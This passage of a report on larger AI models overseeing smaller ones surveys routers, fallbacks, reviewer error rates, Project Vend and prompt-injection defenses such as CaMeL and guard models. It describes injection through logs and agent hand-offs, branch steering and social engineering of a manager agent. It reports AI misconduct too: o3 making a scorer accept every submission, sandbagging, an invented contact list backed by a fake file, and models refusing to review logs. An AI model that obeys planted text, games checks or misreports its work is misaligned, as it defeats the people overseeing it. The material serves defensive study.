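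A router that chooses a model once, before the work starts, also can't react to anything the model reads later, such as a misleading clause in a contract. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection attacks on agents, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because one of the models almost never failed. A router should be most useful when the models have different weaknesses, but Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that they had no suitable data on such models.

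### Sending sensitive requests to a more careful model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. It based this choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools needed and what the user had explicitly asked for. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct, none of which directly measures harm.

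In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a router intended to improve safety. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI's own tests support using a reasoning model for emotional conversations. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the fast model, gpt-5-main. This evidence is only indirect because the prompts were not emotional conversations.

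In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically moving ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. That change concerned harder questions, and we can't tell from it whether the safety routing continued. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described an automatic switching system. The more recent *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* emphasises the user's own choice of how long the model thinks. A user who chooses the fastest setting for a sensitive conversation may unknowingly get less careful behaviour.

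### Falling back to a less capable model

Developers also move requests from a stronger model to a weaker one, which may be safer when the danger comes from what a model can do. A fallback can also be a person or, for a robot, a safe stop, but in their chat and coding products the developers mostly switch to another model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Small classifiers therefore screen for risky biology requests and send them to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. The table shows the routes that Anthropic described in 2026.

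| Model in use | Flagged topic | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Higher-risk cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
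| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback |

The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of Claude's apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

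A false alarm also does less harm when there is a fallback, since the user still gets an answer. This let Anthropic launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report what share the classifier misses, so it's impossible to tell whether the change let more of them through.

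The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback too. If a supplier's contract contained text resembling exploit code, the rest of the contract search might run on Opus 4.8. Someone could plant such text to get a weaker model, as in the attacks on routers, though none of the studies above tested this. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a classifier flags something.

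Developers who build on Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, a blocked request returns a normal success code and a stop reason, which a carelessly written program could treat as a finished answer. Anthropic distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, and its automatic retry applies to the classifier's blocks. A developer who retried every refusal on a weaker model would recreate the problem Joel described, in which a system keeps trying components until one complies.

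OpenAI has moved away from automatic switching for risky requests. *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead delays the answer while it runs an extra safety check. The user can wait or retry with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI says the check will not switch models without telling the user. After enough requests that look risky, the check can apply to everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including unrelated work.

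### Testing the model that answers

Safety tests usually cover one named model, but a product with a router may use several to answer requests. OpenAI published separate results for each GPT-5 model. The unsafe response rate for ChatGPT as a whole would depend on how the router divided the prompts. For example, if 70% of the jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime had gone to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, about 4.8% of the responses would have been unsafe, nearly ten times the rate for gpt-5-thinking alone.

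Usage limits can also determine which model handles a request. When GPT-5 users reached their limit, a mini version took over. In July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant Mini the fallback for users who had reached their GPT-5.5 Instant limit, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). The fallback model doesn't appear in the model picker and isn't available through the API, so an outside tester would have to use up a GPT-5.5 Instant allowance in ChatGPT to reach it.

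A better test sends hazardous requests through the finished product and records which model answers each one. Testers would need to repeat it after a user reaches the usage limit and after a safety fallback, and to include kinds of request missing from the router's training data. The records would also show how many hazardous requests each model receives, which a builder needs to use the error formula.

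## What a larger model's check on a smaller one is worth

A builder who can't rely on a router to send every hazardous request to the larger model can have that model check the smaller one's work instead. In the contract search, Opus could read each letter that Haiku drafts to a supplier before the software sends it. The case for this arrangement rests on five premises:

1. The larger model recognises harm that the smaller one misses.
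2. It sees the evidence it needs.
3. It doesn't make the same errors as the smaller model.
4. It can act in time.
5. Its verdict binds, meaning that an objection really stops the action.

Acting in time is the premise that matters most for robots, because a moving arm usually can't wait a minute for review, as a letter can. The other four premises matter just as much for software, and the check can lose most of its value if any one of them fails.

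### What gets past a check

The formula for an orchestrator that catches some of its workers' errors applies here too. If a share p of the smaller model's actions are unsafe and the check catches a share d of those, the remaining risk is p(1 − d). The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose Haiku proposes 10,000 actions, 1% of them unsafe. The check catches 95% of the unsafe actions and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones.

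| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All actions | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The check cuts the risk from 1% to 0.05%, but only 95 of its 590 alarms (16%) are real. An operator who spends three minutes on each alarm needs almost 30 hours to review them all. The share of real alarms falls as the smaller model gets safer. If only 0.1% of its actions were unsafe, the same check would catch nine or ten unsafe actions and still stop about 500 safe ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be real.

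Developers of older code-checking tools had the same problem. *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, includes a reader's summary of a paper by the developers of Coverity, a program that scans code for bugs. Coverity's developers aimed for a false-positive rate below 20% and considered anything above 30% definitely bad. To keep false alarms below 20% of all alarms in the example, a check that catches 95 unsafe actions could wrongly stop at most 23 of the 9,900 safe ones.

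Operators will be tempted to loosen the check. Suppose they adjust it until it stops only 1% of safe actions, and its detection rate falls to 70%. False alarms drop from 495 to 99, but the number of unsafe actions that get through rises from 5 to 30. Everyone who handles the alarms will notice the drop the same day, while the additional unsafe actions may go unnoticed until one of them does damage. Operators can also loosen a check without changing its settings, by approving flagged actions out of habit. If they approve one in five of the unsafe actions it flags, the system stops 76 unsafe actions instead of 95, and 24 get through.

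How close a real reviewer gets to 95% depends on what it has to find. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several models read human-labelled logs of AI agents at work. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, but only about 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. At that rate, about 20 of the 100 unsafe actions in the example would get through. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that those they tested aren't suited to jobs where nearly every case has to be caught.

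Hall and Thompson had also hoped to test Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to review the logs. They suspect that a different prompt would have worked. In a deployed system, the same refusal would leave the smaller model unchecked if the software treated a missing verdict as approval.

### Does the larger model recognise more?

The gap between the two models seems to matter more than the reviewer's own strength. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or reversing a condition in code. Two models then tried to repair each answer, once with feedback that explained the fix and once without. The researchers selected the cases where only the repair with feedback had worked and asked a judge which repair was better.

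| Model that wrote the repairs | Stronger judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose the working repair | The same model, as judge, chose the working repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 54.4% |

For the small Qwen model, the stronger judge did 13 points better than self-review. For Gemini 3 Flash, which is much closer to the judge in ability, using the judge made no real difference. This favours using a stronger judge when the gap between the models is wide, although the judge still failed on about a fifth of the small model's cases. The judge could also call a tie, so 54.6% is not quite the same as guessing between two options.

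The judge could detect the errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed it an original answer beside the corrupted version, which was otherwise almost identical, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the two repairs differed in many ways at once, and the researchers found that it gave too much weight to style. A reviewer that gives one overall verdict on a letter to a supplier might therefore pass a well-written letter that cites the wrong clause.

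These were mistakes of fact and logic, and a larger model's advantage may be smaller on questions of harm. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On a general benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the labels 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small open-weight models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the averages were 71% and 65%. Some of the choices counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements with the labels, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's lead on general tasks carries over to safety.

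Even a capable reviewer can miss most of the errors in a piece of work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors, and several models reviewed them. GPT-5.4 found just under 40% of the errors per review. Opus found 27% when it reviewed its own work in a new session, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash found between 20% and 24%. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the false facts but only 21% of the missing functions. Software matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand, so the true rates could be higher or lower. None of these reviewers was clearly a larger model than the writer, but the rates are well below the 95% in the example above.

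### What the reviewer reads

Wang and Mannby's aggregators repeated nearly every false report when they had only the report, and none when they also had the source. A reviewer may need both access to the source and some independence from the smaller model's reasoning.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which a teacher model received the start of a student model's flawed solution. When the teacher had to continue the solution, its share of correct answers fell from 82% to 29% as the openings got longer, and the share that ended on the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When it had to list the errors in the same text instead, between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, however badly it did at continuing. The test didn't measure how many errors the teacher overlooked, but the result still suggests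 asking a reviewer to find faults in the work rather than to finish or improve it.

Something similar happened when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. It had about 1,300 transcripts to read, some of them millions of tokens long, and used AI agents for most of the reading. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading.

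Still, a builder may sometimes have reason to show the larger model the smaller one's reasoning. In Song's experiment, Opus reviewed its own work about equally well whether or not it could see the conversation that had produced it, though Song could not verify the records for that comparison. The reasoning can also contain evidence of wrongdoing. In one case that Hall and Thompson's reviewers caught, OpenAI's o3 had written in its reasoning that its change would make the official scorer accept every submission.

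### When both models make the same mistake

The formula p(1 − d) is correct only if d is the reviewer's detection rate on this worker's errors. If the two models share a weakness, they are subject to common-cause failure, and a builder who measures d on a general test set will overestimate it.

Suppose the smaller model makes 100 errors. The reviewer misses all the errors that come from a blind spot the two models share, and 10% of the rest. A second reviewer has the same blind spot, but its other mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. The table gives the expected number of errors that get through.

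| Errors from the shared blind spot | Missed with one reviewer | Missed with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 28 | 20.8 |
| 50 | 55 | 50.5 |

The second reviewer removes nine tenths of the remaining errors if the reviewers have no shared blind spot, but fewer than 5 of 55 if they share 50 errors. The people running the system may not notice the difference, because the reviewers agree in both cases. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unusual or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

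Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced agreement 33% and 13% of the time. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

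They then had the most accurate model from each provider grade the other models, using its own answers as the key. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A larger model that checks a smaller one from the same developer has much the same problem.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between judges and the models they judged. Their measure takes the agreement between two models and subtracts what their accuracy alone would produce:

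similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the similarity measure, two models with independent errors score 0, and two identical, fully confident models score 1. Without an answer key, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to about 8,700 hard questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to the judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

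In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from a smaller model in its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, and passed 71% of them. It passed 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 models and found that models of similar ability make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They acknowledge that all these findings are correlational, and their judges were open-weight models from 2024.

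### Similar within a tier, different across tiers

The rise in similarity that Goel and colleagues found was between models of roughly equal ability, though both studies are often cited as evidence against AI supervision in general. The 2026 experiment by Hossain and colleagues directly compares pairs of similar ability with pairs of unequal ability. On the general benchmark, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between large models from different providers, 0.40 between three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between a large model and a small one.

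In a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer errs on 11% of items, the average for the six large models, and a small worker errs on 34%. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would also be wrong on 11% of the items that the worker got wrong. A correlation of 0.07 between their errors raises that to 14%. If the worker were another large model with the same 11% error rate and a correlation of 0.42, the reviewer would be wrong on 48% of the worker's errors. A mixed system therefore has an advantage in this respect over one that uses the same strong model in every role.

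The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges each item independently, but a reviewer that sees the worker's answer first may lean towards it. The small models were also older and mostly from other developers, so 0.07 may be too low for Opus and Haiku, which share a developer.

A less favourable result comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares specialised judging models with general language models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, and the overlap persisted with each vendor's higher-tier model. Sending doubtful cases on to a language model brought only small gains. The experiment counted disagreement with human graders as an error, so part of the overlap may come from criteria that every model read too literally.

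Adding more large models does less than the number of votes suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges they are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All six large models were equivalent to 1.9. Adding the five small models raised this to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But Sol, Opus and Grok voting without the others were right 93.3% of the time, even though they were equivalent to fewer independent judges.

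A vote among models can't catch an error that they all make. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to 4 of 198 science questions, each time because of a shared convention or assumption. People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in forecasts by three companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters. The human forecasters answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to have a person check a sample of the cases on which all the models agree.

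### Models trained on each other's output

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger one. If that larger model then checks the smaller one, the errors it needs to catch may include some that the smaller model learned from it.

The clearest evidence that student models copy their teachers' mistakes comes from outside language models. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests classifiers that sort the debris of particle collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added. A builder could therefore get a more accurate student whose remaining errors are harder for its teacher to catch.

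For language models, the training method seems to matter. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained a teacher model to cut lists short in about 2% of its answers, then distilled it into a student using two different objectives. Forward KL, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, passed on about two thirds of the error. With reverse KL, which mainly discourages the student from writing things the teacher wouldn't, the error appeared in none of 6,400 samples. This was one artificial, rare error, and neither experiment had the teacher review the student's work. Research cited in *Pramana* (2026) comes closer to testing such a review. It found that a judge favours the output of a model that shares its lineage, by more than judges usually favour their own style.

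A reviewer from another model family avoids some of this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking across families often helps more than checking within one, and that as models get stronger, they become worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families. In Song's experiment, one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Opus. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing families. The mixed pair also missed 65 of the 150 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed about 54.

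### The manager of an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a working system in which one agent supervised another. In the first phase, an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, lost money, and gave discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

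The manager refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the whole price, where a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager, even though the manager would look like a success if judged by discounts alone.

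Anthropic reports approval figures for the manager but not how many approvals were mistakes. Some customers presumably deserved a refund. Anthropic also changed the shopkeeper's tools, instructions and underlying model during this phase, so the manager may not be the reason discounts fell.

The manager and the shopkeeper also ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says this is why they shared many blind spots. The experiment therefore didn't test a larger model's check on a smaller one. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic, and a staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A stronger manager might have known the law, but the experiment can't show whether it would also have been stricter about refunds. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's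 problems came from training models to be helpful, which larger models also go through.

A fixed procedure worked better than the manager. After Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, Claudius's quotes became more realistic.

The manager's authority was also weak. During a vote on what to name the manager, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that a staff member, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* later tested the shop in their newsroom. According to Particle News' *Anthropic's AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, they used fake board minutes to sideline the manager, and the shop gave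 away stock.

In both incidents, people got round the manager by changing what the agents believed about who was in charge, without having to change the manager's judgement about any particular sale. A refusal is harder to get round if the payment software enforces it and accepts approvals only from an account that neither the shopkeeper nor its customers can use. The fake minutes could then still have fooled the shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper could not have given away the stock on its own.

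## Patterns for supervising smaller models in software operations

A rule in the payment software still applies when fake board minutes mislead an agent. Builders can put similar rules around any small model to govern what the larger model reads, what the smaller one may send back, what each may do, which actions wait for review, and when a person decides.

Suppose an online retailer uses Haiku to monitor server alarms and propose fixes, which Opus must approve. An alarm reports that the order database has stopped responding, so Haiku reads the log and proposes a restart. The database is actually responding slowly while it repairs itself after a disk fault, and restarting it now would destroy the last hour's orders. The log also records whatever customers type into the site's search box, so an outsider can insert text that Haiku will read. If Opus sees only a two-line report that the database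 has hung, it will probably approve the restart.

### The larger model reads the decisive source

Under this pattern, Haiku has to identify and quote the log lines its proposal is based on. Ordinary software checks that the quoted words appear in the log. Opus then reads that part of the log, including the lines before and after, and decides whether to approve the proposal.

This pattern deals with reports that misstate or omit what the source contains. In Wang and Mannby's small trials, a quotation rule prevented most failures, and having the orchestrator read the record prevented all of them. The cost is low if Opus reads only the relevant part. At the prices given earlier, reading 5,000 tokens of log with Opus 5.5 costs 2 cents, so checking 200 proposals a day would cost $4.

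In the restart example, Opus would probably see a line, written a minute before the alarm, that records the start of a repair. Opus might miss this if it saw only a quotation, because Haiku could quote a genuine line about a connection timing out and leave out the one about the repair.

The larger model also has to open the source, not just confirm that it exists. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look it up, it created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

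Reid and colleagues recommend external re-grounding, which means regularly checking the facts that agents rely on against something outside the system. Here, software could send the database a simple query and time the reply. That would expose a faulty alarm, which even careful log reading would not. But if a broken network link had caused the alarm, the test query might fail for the same reason, and Opus would have two pieces of evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

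### A quarantined reader handles untrusted text

Reading the log also exposes Opus to any customer text it contains. This matters more if Opus can run commands as well as approve them, so the instance that reads the log should have no tools and return only an approval or a rejection.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a general defense against instructions planted in outside text. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so it can't act on planted instructions even if they fool it. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as named variables, and the privileged model can direct where a variable goes without seeing its contents.

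The design still lets an attacker change the values. If the task is to email a report to an address in some meeting notes, planted text can supply a different address. Willison later welcomed CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, partly because it addressed a flaw in his pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL works in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in restricted Python.
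2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract values from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks those tags and allows or denies the call.

Narrow jobs can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each document has its own isolated reader, which returns only a restricted value such as yes or no. In the contract search, each reader could return whether its contract allows a price rise without notice, the clause number, and whether any document the contract refers to is missing. A misleading contract could then distort only its own entry.

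Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms like this, which they call structured handoffs, for ordinary errors too. Software can reject a report with an empty field, so with such a form the reader of the fuel-cost contract could not have skipped the question of the missing annex, though it could still have answered wrongly.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether CaMeL still works when agents delegate to one another, and found that an attack can succeed at the hand-off. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator's program inserted text from a database into its instruction to a messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. A sentence planted in the database therefore made the messaging agent also email the applicants' data to an outsider, even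 though CaMeL protected every agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. The table shows the percentage of 949 attack attempts that succeeded against each model.

| Model in every role | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
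| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When each agent was protected separately, only about nine of more than 4,700 attempted attacks succeeded, all through the hand-off. But the benchmark adapts attacks written for single agents, so an attacker who targeted the hand-off would probably do better. No attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5, but that doesn't mean it is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks.

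CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. One reason is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so builders have to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

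Each test used the same model as planner and reader, so none of these figures comes from a mixed system. The design still seems to suit one. The protection doesn't depend on the reader resisting anything, so a weak reader can return wrong values but can't break the protection. A strong planner also loses less usefulness under this design than a weak one.

For the restart, Haiku would choose a server from a fixed list and a condition from four options: normal, slow, repairing or not answering. A planted search query telling the system to delete its backups would never reach the planner. But the plan presumably includes a step that requests a restart if a server isn't answering. An attacker can trigger the restart by getting Haiku to pick that option, and Haiku can also trigger it through a misreading. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent it.

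### Permissions follow consequences

If planted text can still select an action from the plan, the possible damage depends on which actions the plan may include. It's tempting to give the larger model more authority because it makes fewer mistakes. But suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong action costs L, and asking a person costs c. Ignoring the cost of delay, the model should act alone only if

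p × L < c

Suppose asking costs $20 and Haiku is wrong 4% of the time. A mistaken restart of one web server costs $50, so the expected loss is $2 and Haiku can go ahead without asking. A mistaken restart of the order database costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $4,000. Even if Opus is wrong only 1% of the time, its expected loss on the database is $1,000, fifty times the cost of asking. In this example, the expected loss depends far more on the server than on the model.

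The system's operators first sort its actions by the worst harm each could cause. In a plant, they would have to do this for each machine, because stopping one pump may be harmless and stopping another dangerous. Software then gives an agent permission for one type of action on one target for a short time, and checks that permission again when the agent uses it.

Reid and colleagues recommend both parts of the software's job. Each delegation should narrow the permissions passed down, and each privileged action should need fresh authorisation, particularly after a delay or a hand-off. A request from another agent should never count as proof of authority, since that assumption is what makes laundering work. Their other controls limit how long damage can continue:

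- every agent has its own identity and doesn't borrow a user's credentials;
- sub-agents shut down when their orchestrator does, and expire after a set time in any case;
- the platform caps the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use.

Claude Code doesn't apply this pattern by default. Its built-in sub-agents keep the main conversation's permission rules even when a user switches them to Haiku, so anyone who adds a cheaper sub-agent should check what it can edit or run as well as what it costs.

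The case for narrow permissions rests on long practice in computer security more than on experiments with language models. Reid and colleagues bring together existing research and industry practice but don't measure how many failures each control prevents.

With these limits, Haiku could restart a web server by itself, but neither model could restart the database without a person's approval. A series of actions that are each permitted could still do serious damage. If Haiku misread a network fault as twelve server faults, it could restart all twelve web servers and take the site down. A cap on restarts per hour would prevent this, but it would also slow the repair when all twelve did need restarting.

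### Review is compulsory before irreversible steps

An orchestrator that can choose when to call a reviewer will sometimes skip the review, as happened in about a quarter of Quesma's runs. With compulsory review, the software holds every irreversible action until an approval is recorded. The reviewer sees the exact command and the evidence for it. The approval covers only that command and expires after a few minutes. The software treats a timeout or a missing verdict as a refusal.

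It matters that the software enforces the verdict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested several existing guards (models that check an agent's planned action) against prompt injection. On average, the guards detected 59% of the attacks, but fewer than four in ten of those detected were blocked. This suggests that a warning often fails to stop an attack if the agent is free to carry on.

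Review takes time, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that need it. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending a person any action that is irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or outside the organisation. They also recommend saving checkpoints so that operators can return to the last good state, which can make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. If the software copied the database before restarting it, a mistaken restart would cause some downtime instead of losing an hour of orders, though customers would have to wait while a large database was copied.

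A check just before the action may also come too late to correct the reasoning behind it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the restart example, the mistake was the diagnosis that the database had hung. A reviewer who is asked only whether the restart command is correct may never question that diagnosis.

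Compulsory review would stop Haiku from restarting the database without Opus's approval, and the expiry time would stop it from using an old approval after conditions had changed. The review wouldn't catch a diagnosis that both models got wrong, or a harmful action that nobody had thought to put on the list.

### Blocking an action or sending it back

When a reviewer objects to an action, it can block the action or explain the problem and let the worker try again. Sun and colleagues built a system called TRIAD to test the second option. Before each tool call, a guard allows the action, refuses it, or returns it with written feedback. The agent can then revise its plan, and the guard checks the new version, for up to three attempts.

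The guard, Tri-Guard, is a 9-billion-parameter model trained on about 5,300 examples of agents at work. The paper compares it with TS-Guard, an earlier guard that judges each action safe or unsafe, and with the same model before the extra training. All three ran inside TRIAD. The table shows results, as percentages averaged over four agents, on tasks in which a tool's output contained a planted instruction.

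| Guard | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 41.5 | 3.6 |
| TS-Guard | 4.0 | 24.2 | 56.2 |
| Untrained 9B model | 5.4 | 26.5 | 53.2 |
| Tri-Guard | 7.8 | 72.7 | 16.1 |

In 1,000 attacked tasks, Tri-Guard would let through about 38 more attacks than TS-Guard and complete about 485 more tasks for users. That is probably a good exchange where an attack can do little damage, as in a system that sorts support tickets. If the system can restart the order database, the harm from 38 extra attacks could easily outweigh the benefit.

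The option to revise wasn't enough by itself, since the untrained model had the same three choices and the agents it checked still refused more than half the time. Tri-Guard was trained to recognize when to ask for a revision, so these results show the combined effect of the training and the feedback. They also don't show how well a larger model supervises a smaller one, because Tri-Guard was smaller than at least one of the agents it checked, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

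Feedback also has drawbacks when there is no planted text. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, agents refused 1.6% of the time without a guard and 15.6% of the time with Tri-Guard. In a test with Qwen3, the average time per step rose from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds. Long exchanges were rare, and the next check settled 93% of revision requests.

Repeated attempts also give an unsafe action more chances to pass. If a guard misses 5% of unsafe proposals and its misses are independent, a worker that submits one in three wordings will get it through 14% of the time. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether this explains Tri-Guard's higher attack rate, but the added risk is a reason to cap the number of attempts and to treat a second objection as final for irreversible actions.

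For the restart, useful feedback would be that the log shows a repair in progress and that Haiku should check on the repair before restarting. Haiku could then propose waiting ten minutes. This is better than simply refusing the restart, which would leave the alarm unresolved.

### Doubtful actions go to a person

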